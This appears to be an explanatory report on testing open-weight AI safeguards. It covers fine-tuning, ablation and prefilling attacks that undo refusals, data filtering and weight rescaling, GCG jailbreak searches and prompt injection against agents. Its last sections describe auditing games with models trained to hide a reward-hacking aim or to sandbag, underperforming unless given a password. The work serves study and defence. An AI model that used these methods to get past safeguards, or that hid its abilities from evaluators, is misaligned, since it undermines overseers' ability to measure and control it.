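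### TamperBench: a search over attacks

Defences were nearly impossible to compare because each team had used different attacks and scores. In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built common software for comparing them and applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them using only harmless data, and the ninth altered the model's internal representations while it ran.

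For each pairing of model and attack, the software tried 40 combinations of settings. It kept the most harmful result that did not reduce the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10 per cent. The harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, reflected whether an answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. The limit on lost ability was needed because, without it, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as highly harmful but whose MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent.

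For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. The most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful examples built around a jailbreak prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as effective, with an average score of 0.82 compared with 0.84 for jailbreak-tuning. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so larger models do not seem to resist these attacks any better.

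TAR reduced the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, more than any other defence. But the TAR model scored only about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45 per cent for the original. Part of this loss came from not answering in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. Because the 10 per cent limit applied to the defended model's own score, the attackers only had to preserve the limited ability that remained.

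Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They then tuned two of the defences against a weak attack with at most 64 steps and only 2 per cent harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength LoRA fine-tuning, however, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. These results concern refusals, not whether a model that lacks dangerous knowledge could regain it.

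### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM both interfere with the path fine-tuning takes as it changes the weights step by step. Directional ablation doesn't follow that path, because it makes a single edit calculated from the model's activations. Anyone who runs a model can also use *prefilling*, which leaves the weights unchanged and supplies the first few words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

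Kuo and colleagues tried both on Llama 3.1 8B with versions of TAR and SEAM that they had trained to protect refusals. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after ablation, for two sets of questions.

| Safeguard | BeaverTails, before | BeaverTails, after | AdvBench, before | AdvBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 | 85 | 5 | 97 |
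| SEAM | 2 | 73 | 0 | 96 |
| TAR | 5 | 26 | 4 | 62 |

Prefilling had much less effect on these models, though it worked better on smaller ones. On the 3-billion-parameter version of SEAM, prefilling raised the success rate on BeaverTails from 3 to 20 per cent, and combining it with ablation raised the rate to 80 per cent.

The ablation figures apply to a persistent attacker, because the researchers made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as successful if any version complied. Ten versions, chosen by testing them on separate questions, achieved on average 85 per cent of the success rate of all 96. TAR's advantage is also uncertain. For a third set of questions, HarmBench, the paper gives TAR's success rate under the full search as 33 per cent in one place and 77 per cent in another. The training that made the paper's version of TAR resistant also lowered its score on a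 general-knowledge test from 68 per cent to 47.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reached a similar conclusion with three other models, including a Llama with a self-destructing safeguard. Ablation substantially increased harmful answers, as did malicious system prompts combined with prefilling.

To defend against ablation, Kuo and colleagues included it in the training, using a method called ART. Each round ablates the model, then trains the starting weights to make the ablated version worse at producing harmful answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 99 to 65 per cent but left that of fine-tuning at about 77 per cent. Combining ART with TAR gave 67 per cent for ablation and 43 per cent for fine-tuning, which was better overall but still far from secure.

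An attack that trained first on ordinary text and then on biology also defeated an early version of TAR, leaving it with 58.7 per cent accuracy. After the researchers added a short form of that attack to the attacks simulated in training, accuracy after the full attack fell to 29.7 per cent. They took this as evidence that developers can repair individual weaknesses. It also means that a test made up mostly of attacks used in training will overestimate the defence's strength, because an attacker can choose a different one.

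### What a credible test contains

A credible test includes attacks the defence was not trained against, and at least one that someone who understands the defence designed to defeat it. Qi and colleagues found the weakness in TAR's early steps by plotting the attacker's error over time, which a standard list of attacks would not have revealed. In their survey of open problems with open-weight models, Casper and colleagues point out that pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging models and quantization can also weaken safety, but that researchers have not tested them adversarially against tamper-resistant training. Testers who leave these out should say so and limit their claim to the attacks they tried.

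Testers also need to search over settings and repeat each attack. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five, there is a 33 per cent chance that five independent runs will all fail, and an 11 per cent chance that ten will. Testers should use well-established training software, because a badly written attack makes a defence look strong. They should also report the worst result as well as the average.

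Testers should run the same attacks on the undefended model. If an attack takes 50 training steps to succeed on the undefended model and 500 on the defended one, the defence has multiplied the attacker's training by ten. Without the undefended result, testers can't tell how much of the 500 steps is due to the defence. They should also measure how well the defended model writes, calculates and programs before and after each attack, because resistance to tampering has no practical value if the defence itself has ruined the model.

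A claim that a model has unlearned certain facts requires extra checks. The model should still be unable to produce those facts when testers change the format of the questions, compress the model, fine-tune it on unrelated material, or teach it other facts from the same field. If the facts reappear in any of these tests, that is strong evidence that the model still contained them. Passing every test is weaker evidence that they were removed, because some other method might recover them.

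### How much the defences raise an attacker's costs

TAR's developers say that it raises the initial effort needed for misuse, that attackers can eventually get around it, and that it should supplement other protections. Qi and colleagues agree that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases. This is a reasonable aim, since locks and passwords also work by making attacks harder, but its value depends on how much more effort attackers need.

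Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has repeatedly undone ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. They say the best resistance independent testers have confirmed is several hundred steps, perhaps ten times as many, although developers often claim thousands or tens of thousands. The defences that last longest also tend to damage the model most.

Fine-tuning can cost so little that even a tenfold increase would leave the price low. Qi and colleagues estimate that 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on the 8-billion-parameter TAR model took about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A data-centre processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under 40 minutes, for little more than a dollar at a rental price of $2 an hour. Forty such runs, as many as TamperBench used for each attack, would cost about $50. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number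 of parameters a model uses at a time, and skill and training examples cost extra, but one person can pay for all of this and others can then download the altered model.

The defences may be more useful against accidental damage. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents isn't searching, as an attacker would, for the settings that most weaken the model's refusals. In TamperBench, a defence called CRL reduced Llama 3 8B's average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, and left its general ability about the same. CRL made no difference to average harmfulness under deliberate attack.

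## Testing models trained without dangerous data

Unlearning usually leaves knowledge in a model that an attacker can recover. Data filtering is meant to prevent this by removing dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. An attacker then has to supply the missing knowledge, which requires finding suitable documents and telling good ones from bad.

A filter can fail even if it catches every dangerous document, because a model may work out a missing fact from others it did learn. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts which abilities will emerge from a given collection of text, which Casper and colleagues list as an open problem. A developer who has filtered the data therefore still has to test the model.

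### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and others on unfiltered data. Other open studies of filtering at the time had used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried to filter out the kind of biology that WMDP tests. This material is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can use it as a stand-in for knowledge too dangerous to work with.

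The filter had two stages. For the first, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects, and compiled a list of 6,178 terms that are much rarer in ordinary biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training data. More than 90 per cent passed this way, and the check needs only a text search, which takes little compute.

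The remaining documents went to a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to recognise the target material. They set it to reject any document with an estimated probability of about 1 per cent or more of containing that material, because they preferred losing harmless text to letting dangerous text through. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the filter would have removed less than 1 per cent of the pretraining documents.

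Building and running both stages took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre processors.

On a set of labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98 per cent of the target material, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. At that rate, about 1,800 of every 100,000 target documents in a training collection would get through. The real number could be higher, since web text is more varied than the scientific papers that made up much of the labelled set.

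### What the filtered models knew

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a separate phase with extra scientific and instructional text. The researchers tried the filter in four combinations, using either both stages or the term list alone, which rejects everything it flags.

The researchers also had to deal with a flaw in WMDP, which is that some answers can be guessed from the options alone. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, and three language models all chose the correct answer to 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. The researchers dropped those 405 from their multiple-choice test. In a second test, they showed the model each question without listing the four options together, calculated how likely it was to produce each answer, and took the most likely one. Random guessing scores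 25 per cent on both tests. The table gives percentages, and the last column averages four tests of general knowledge and language.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in the last phase | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.0 |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Terms only | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
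| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Both stages | Terms only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The remaining lead could come from real knowledge, or from shortcuts that still worked after the 405 questions were removed. General ability hardly changed. The differences between the four filters on the biology tests are mostly small enough to be due to chance.

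A low score could also mean that the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the model had not learned how to take the test. To check this, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other fields. Both gained about 2 points in biology, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The unfiltered model was also weak at biology. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, scores 65 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can keep a weak model from learning a subject. A stronger model, trained on far more text, might learn more from the documents the filter misses.

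### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on two passes through 24,453 papers about the target subjects, which came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 training steps. They ran the attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted it throughout, and the researchers report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences.

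The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, a defence added after training that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly made circuit breaking fail but did not change the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if circuit breaking hides knowledge that filtering keeps a model from learning. Filtering was less effective when the researchers altered the models' activations directly. This attack raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not scores with the options hidden, so the researchers suspect that it taught the models to take tests rather than biology.

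Ten thousand steps is a lot for this kind of research, but an attacker could continue for much longer. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which costs roughly $130 at a rate of $30 an hour for eight. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that training data is more likely than computing to hold attackers back. The WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to put together, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to collect. It is unknown how good the data has to be for an attack to work. The papers used in the attack all came from a public database, so the expense is in choosing them.

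The researchers tried to improve on filtering by adding false biology to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers with plausible errors, or replace their content with nonsense about cell structure. Neither version clearly helped, and training on these texts often raised the models' biology scores. Even false text may make a model more familiar with a subject's vocabulary, which helps on multiple-choice questions.

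Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. In a smaller experiment, O'Brien and colleagues took a model whose developers had filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of its training data, and fine-tuned it to comply with harmful requests. It was only slightly more resistant than an unfiltered model, and easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples. Their explanation is that a model needs specific facts to answer a technical question, which come from a small set of documents, whereas it can learn rudeness or compliance almost anywhere.

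### When the attacker supplies the text

The filter gave no protection against an attacker who already had the right document. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the target subjects, then asked the models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because they had learned to read scientific English well enough from the rest of their training data to find the answer.

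Circuit breaking made up for this weakness, because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both defences performed best overall. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and also supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a person can find a document that states the answer, a model with a search tool saves them some reading and little else. This applies less well to a model that can read 50 papers, identify a contradiction between two of them and suggest which to trust. Their questions each drew on a single abstract, so they did not test that ability. A tester who wants to know what a filtered model would do for an attacker should give it a search tool and a task that requires several documents.

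### Rescaling the weights

Many different sets of weights can represent the same model, and some train much faster than others. Resistance measured in training steps therefore depends on the particular weights as well as on the model's knowledge. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used this to challenge the Deep Ignorance result.

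Their method changes the part of a model that calculates how much information each token should draw from another. One matrix of weights, W_Q, turns the activations x of the first token into a list of numbers called a query. Another, W_K, turns the activations y of the second token into a key. The dot product of the two lists gives the score. If someone multiplies W_Q by a number α and divides W_K by the same number, the score stays the same:

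$$(\alpha W_Q x)\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{\alpha} W_K y\right) = (W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y)$$

Every answer the model gives is therefore unchanged, apart from rounding. Its response to training is not. Consider a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is their product ab. Let g be the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error rises as the output rises. The gradient is then gb for a and ga for b, and a training step of size η gives a new output of

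$$(a-\eta g b)(b-\eta g a) = ab - \eta g\,(a^2+b^2) + \eta^2 g^2 ab$$

For small steps the last term is negligible, so the output changes at a rate proportional to a² + b². The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) both give an output of 1, but a² + b² is 2 for the first and just over 64 for the second, so the second model's output changes about 32 times as fast. If ηg is −0.01, one step moves the first model's output from 1 to 1.02 and the second's from 1 to 1.64.

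Rosati and colleagues applied the rescaling to the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model and to the one filtered by terms alone. The rescaling takes a single pass over the query and key weights and needs no data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,173 WMDP biology questions, in 293 updates of four questions each, and held out 100 questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-back questions (%) | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
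|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned the training questions as fast as the unfiltered one. The opposite adjustment made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had seen all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien's team measured was an artefact of how the weights were scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

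### How far the objection reaches

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The near-tie of 69.3 and 68.9 per cent is for questions the models had trained on. On the held-back questions, which test knowledge better, rescaling cut the filtered model's deficit from 15 points to 6. With only 100 questions, the remaining 6 points could be due to chance, but so could part of the improvement.

The comparison is also uneven because Rosati and colleagues looked for a faster version of the filtered model but tested the unfiltered model only as released and in a slower version. They argue, correctly, that a guarantee of resistance has to hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can easily reach. If the unfiltered model also has a faster version, the gap between the two models may reopen.

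They also used all 1,273 questions, including the 405 that models can answer without reading the question. Fine-tuning on such questions can teach a model to spot the likely answer from its form, which may explain some of the filtered model's rise on the full set from 40 per cent before any attack to 54 per cent.

The largest difference between the two studies is the attack budget. Rosati's attack showed each model 1,172 short questions. O'Brien's ran for 10,000 updates, 34 times as many as Rosati's, with 16 long passages in each. A short attack mostly measures how fast a model starts to learn, which is where scaling should matter most. If the filtered models had only been learning more slowly, O'Brien's attack would have given them much more time to catch up. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat the long attack with rescaled weights, which would settle the matter. They say their conclusion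 covers only their own runs and attack budget.

The effect of rescaling is also hard to predict. In the two-weight example, an α of 1/24 should speed up training more than an α of 8, but it slowed the unfiltered model down. Very large steps can overshoot, and a real model's query and key weights need not start out equal in size. The example also assumes plain gradient descent, while many attackers would use an optimiser such as Adam, which divides each weight's step by the usual size of its gradient. Adam's first step would move the pair (8, 1/8) only about four times as fast as (1, 1).

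A mathematical argument does show that missing information alone can't guarantee slow relearning. Suppose a model receives an input X, which is either +1 or −1, and should output X. It outputs aX, and its developer releases it with a = 0. The output is then always 0 and contains no information about the right answer. But a single training step of size 1 changes a to 1, which makes every answer correct. A filtered language model could be in a similar position if it has learned so much ordinary biology that the missing facts are easy to add.

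Rescaling takes so little work that testers should include it in every fine-tuning attack on a filtered model, along with a search over learning rates and optimisers. They should rescale both the filtered model and an unfiltered one, and judge the result on questions that neither has trained on. Rescaling also protects against a developer who scales the weights, by accident or on purpose, so that short attacks fail. Rosati and colleagues found that rescaling a small model that had gone through unlearning cut the number of steps to recovery from 280 to 25, though in only one run.

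The unfiltered model is the expensive part of such a test. Each Deep Ignorance model took about 15,600 processor-hours, or about $31,000 at $2 an hour, so the team could afford to train several. Training a leading model twice to measure a filter's effect would cost many millions. Developers can train pairs of small models instead, but it is unclear whether the results carry over to large ones.

### Filtering in released models

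OpenAI filtered the training data of gpt-oss, but its worst-case tests give little reason to think that this helped. Casper and colleagues count it as a case of ineffective filtering. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a lot, and note that developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much compute they used to do it. Another likely reason the filtering was ineffective is that the biology version could search the web for missing knowledge, much as the abstracts supplied it in the Deep Ignorance test.

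Several Chinese developers have since tried filtering hacking material out of their training data. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. During development, the company found that hacking material had got into two later stages of training, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. These were mid-training, which comes between pretraining and fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, where some exercises consisted of finding software flaws. Moonshot removed the material from both stages and kept the general programming exercises.

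Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with a similar version trained without the filtering. On an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 90.5 per cent, according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (The Indian Express). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

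The new model gained 48 points on its predecessor and would have gained 57.5 without filtering, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. When NIST tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, but many small organisations don't have any either.

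This may be partly because the filtering came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filter could not affect what the base model had already learned. Moonshot's aim was also modest, since it said it did not want to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model can meet that standard and still be better at hacking than any other model that anyone can download. Moonshot's comparison covers the model as released, so it doesn't show how quickly an attacker could train the model on the missing exercises.

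According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in the training data for Hy4, which it released on 4 November, to defensive content. It filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems).

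Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba's latest flagship Qwen model also has reduced attack abilities and better defensive ones. But Alibaba did not release that model's weights, which protects it against tampering far better than any filter could. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI security company Fangcun AI, considers removing attack material from the training data a good balance between cost and effectiveness, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). That seems fair as long as nobody relies on the removal to stop attackers, since its effect is modest.

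### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

The Deep Ignorance filter could be simple because dangerous biology has its own vocabulary. Fewer than one document in ten contained two of the filter's 6,178 terms, and a model can do without most of those documents and still write, calculate and program. Hacking has some specialised vocabulary too, but most of the skill is reading code, following data through a program and spotting the programmer's mistakes. A model learns all of this from ordinary programming text, so a developer who removed that text could not sell the model as a programming assistant.

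Attackers and defenders also need much of the same knowledge. A report that explains how to fix a flaw usually explains what the flaw is. Criminals use reverse engineering, but so do analysts who study the criminals' software, and companies pay for penetration tests to find their weaknesses before someone else does. Tencent's filter therefore probably made Hy4 less useful to some defenders. Casper and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering can limit abilities this closely intertwined.

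Hacking skills may also be easier to add to a model than knowledge of dangerous biology. A computer can check whether an exploit works, so an attacker can use reinforcement learning on deliberately vulnerable programs, many of which are freely available. The model then finds its own solutions. Dangerous biology has no such automatic check, so an attacker needs documents or experts.

Training on such exercises doesn't always work. It barely helped gpt-oss, while GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking through later training alone. The strength of the base model or the amount and quality of the training may explain the difference. To learn whether a filter like Moonshot's would withstand this training, a tester has to train the filtered model itself on at least as many exercises as the developer removed.

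## Finding failures that prompting misses

Full access is also useful for testing a model that customers won't be able to change, because they can still send it any text they like. Testers can't try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, more than the number of particles in the known universe. Testers who only send prompts learn the worst behaviour they happened to trigger, but the model may be capable of worse. With the weights, they can use gradients to choose which inputs to try, or change the model itself and see how easily the bad behaviour appears.

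### How gradients guide the search

The tester starts with a request that the model refuses and looks for extra text that will make it comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG adds a string of tokens after the request and changes those tokens to lower the error −log p, where p is the probability that the model begins its answer with a chosen compliant phrase.

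Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, e. The gradient g shows how fast the error would rise if each of these numbers increased slightly. If another token has the list e′, swapping it in changes the error by approximately

$$g \cdot (e' - e)$$

Suppose e is (1, 0), g is (0.5, −1) and the new token's list is (0, 1). Subtracting e from the new token's list gives (−1, 1), so the estimated change is (−1 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) = −1.5. If the estimate is right, the compliant opening becomes exp(1.5), or about 4.5, times as likely.

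With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token string has about a million possible single-token swaps, and one gradient calculation estimates the effect of each. The estimates are rough because swapping a whole token is a large change, so the software runs the model on a few hundred promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process with the new string. To find a string that works for many requests or on several models, it adds up the gradients from all of them.

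Zou and colleagues optimised a string on 25 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, and it also worked on 84 per cent of 100 new ones. A string from an earlier gradient method worked on 35 per cent. A successful search produces a prompt that a customer could type, so the developer can confirm the failure through the ordinary service.

A search for jailbreaks can succeed more often without gradients. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) compared GCG, which uses gradients, with a search that doesn't, allowing both the same number of trials on Llama 2 7B. It reports success rates of about 80 per cent without gradients and 45 per cent for GCG.

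*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found a similar result for AI agents that read emails and web pages. The researchers hid instructions in this material to make the agent do something its user had not asked for, an attack called *prompt injection*. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 24 per cent of attempts. A method in which GPT-5 wrote the instructions and revised them after seeing the agent's response succeeded in 45 per cent, and took less than half the time for single tasks. GCG did no worse when the researchers replaced its gradient with random choices.

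Better search software can make gradients more useful. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave AI coding agents more than 30 published attack methods and had them write better ones within a fixed computing budget. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that screens messages for harmful content. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got 48 per cent past the filter, and the best new one got 80 per cent past. The agents also developed methods on three unrelated small models. One of those methods succeeded in every test against a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers had trained it to resist prompt injection, compared with 82 per cent for the best earlier method. A tester who ran only the 2023 version of GCG could therefore badly underestimate how often a model fails.

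### Whether the inputs work on other models

An attacker without a closed model's weights can run the search on open models and hope the resulting strings also work on the closed one. Zou and colleagues optimised strings on up to four open models, all versions of Vicuna and Guanaco, and tried them on commercial models with 388 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded. The last column counts a request as a success if any of four strings worked, where the fourth string was the other three joined together.

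| Model | Request alone | Best single string | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 79.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0.0 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |

The researchers suggested that the strings worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. The PaLM 2 figures favor the attacker, since the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful. They also found that running the search too long made strings less likely to work on other models, probably because the strings fitted the source models too closely.

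More recent results are mixed. *TAO-Attack* (2026) optimised a string on Vicuna 7B that worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo 82 per cent of the time but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* raised its success rate on GPT-4 from 12 to 22 per cent by using a more varied set of source models.

In a test of newer models, Hofer and colleagues took strings that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven others. The strings succeeded in 22 to 36 per cent of attempts on larger Qwen models, but in fewer than 2 per cent on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was more vulnerable, with strings optimised to work across many tasks succeeding in 7.7 per cent of attempts.

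*SlotGCG* (2026) reports much better transfer. Its strings, also optimised on Vicuna 7B, worked on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro about as often as the original GCG strings did in 2023, or more often. The two studies set different tasks, which may explain some of the disagreement. *SlotGCG* counted any harmful answer as a success, while Hofer's attacks had to make an agent carry out a particular action, such as sending an email to the right address. The newest closed models in either study date from 2025.

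When attacks developed on open models fail on a closed model, outsiders have a harder time attacking it, but that doesn't show the model is safe. GPT-5 resisted almost every string optimised on open models. When Hofer and colleagues ran their automated attacker against GPT-5 itself, about 5 per cent of attempts succeeded, but for 30 per cent of the tasks, at least one of four separate searches worked. Testers therefore have to search for a closed model's failures on that model, and only those with internal access can use gradients to do so.

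### Changing the model to estimate what prompts can do

A tester can also change the model and use the result to estimate how badly it would respond to prompts nobody has tried yet. Che, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), using 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through unlearning. To produce 64 of them, the researchers applied eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge related to biological weapons and saved eight versions from each training run. The 65th model was the published version of TAR, the defence that trains against simulated attacks.

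They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt: two used gradients, one searched for extra text to which the model assigned a high probability, one had another language model write and revise the text, and one used text written by a person. The other six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one on Wikipedia text and two, in different ways, on biology papers. The researchers designed every attack to work on any question, so that none could succeed by simply forcing one particular answer.

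The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions for the original model and three of the defences. Guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Testers who only sent prompts to the circuit-breaking model would have concluded that it had almost no knowledge of the subject. Fine-tuning showed that it had kept most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning also took much less computation than the gradient-guided prompt searches, which ran the model thousands of times.

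#### How well tampering predicted prompt attacks

Che and colleagues compared how much each attack increased accuracy across the 65 models. The better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 models. For a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied a prompt attack that only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew about. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

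A large increase from fine-tuning did not necessarily mean that prompts would also work well. Altering the activations, deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text better indicated which models were more vulnerable to prompts. Of these, only deleting weights and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still predicted the results of the institute's attack reasonably well.

The researchers also used the results of some attacks to predict how well the most successful prompt attack would work on each model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 with four prompt attacks as predictors, and 0.83 with the best mixture of prompt and tampering attacks. The share of the variation between models that the predictions explained (the square of the correlation) therefore rose from 59 to 69 per cent, which is a useful improvement but leaves almost a third unexplained.

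A second experiment tested refusals in nine other versions of Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning again usually beat prompting, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation between tampering and ordinary prompt attacks. Tampering did correlate well with a commercial attack from Haize Labs that spreads a request over several messages.

#### Why the estimate is cautious but proves nothing

A successful prompt attack gives a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Fine-tuning usually gives a higher estimate, so a developer who plans for behavior that bad will usually be prepared for prompts that nobody has found yet. Che and colleagues compare this with testing a building under heavier loads than it should ever have to bear.

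But fine-tuning is not guaranteed to do better than every prompt. It did worse than the institute's attack on five models, and on the original Llama even the best tampering attack did worse than the best prompt. Someone could also invent a much better prompt attack. The 65 models are less varied than one might expect from their number, because most are snapshots from the same eight training runs and all come from one fairly small model. The estimates also did not carry over well to other questions, as tampering results on WMDP were only weakly related to the models' results on a different biology test from the institute.

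The estimate can also be too pessimistic for a closed model. The 38-point gap between the best prompt and the best tampering attack on the circuit-breaking model may reflect knowledge that no prompt could bring out, or someone may find the right prompt a month after release. The experiment can't distinguish these cases, so a developer has to weigh the drawbacks of unnecessary protection against the harm the knowledge could do.

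### Searching for a hidden aim

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. To find out whether testers would notice a hidden aim, researchers run *auditing games*, in which they plant an aim in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

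Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the system that grades its answers without doing what the developers want, and to hide this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The result shows that people can uncover a planted objective even when the model has learned to hide it, but one model and four teams are too few to show how much any particular tool or kind of access contributed. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) notes that prefilling the model's answers brought out partial hints of the objective.

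#### Models that hide what they can do

Testers did much worse in a later game that the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team prepared five models. Two performed below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

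The investigating team first had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and use *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise deception from a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, wrongly flagging all three harmless models and missing one of the two that were underperforming. Prompting failed because the other team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a weaker model's answers. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one underperforming model but also gave false alarms on models with odd habits.

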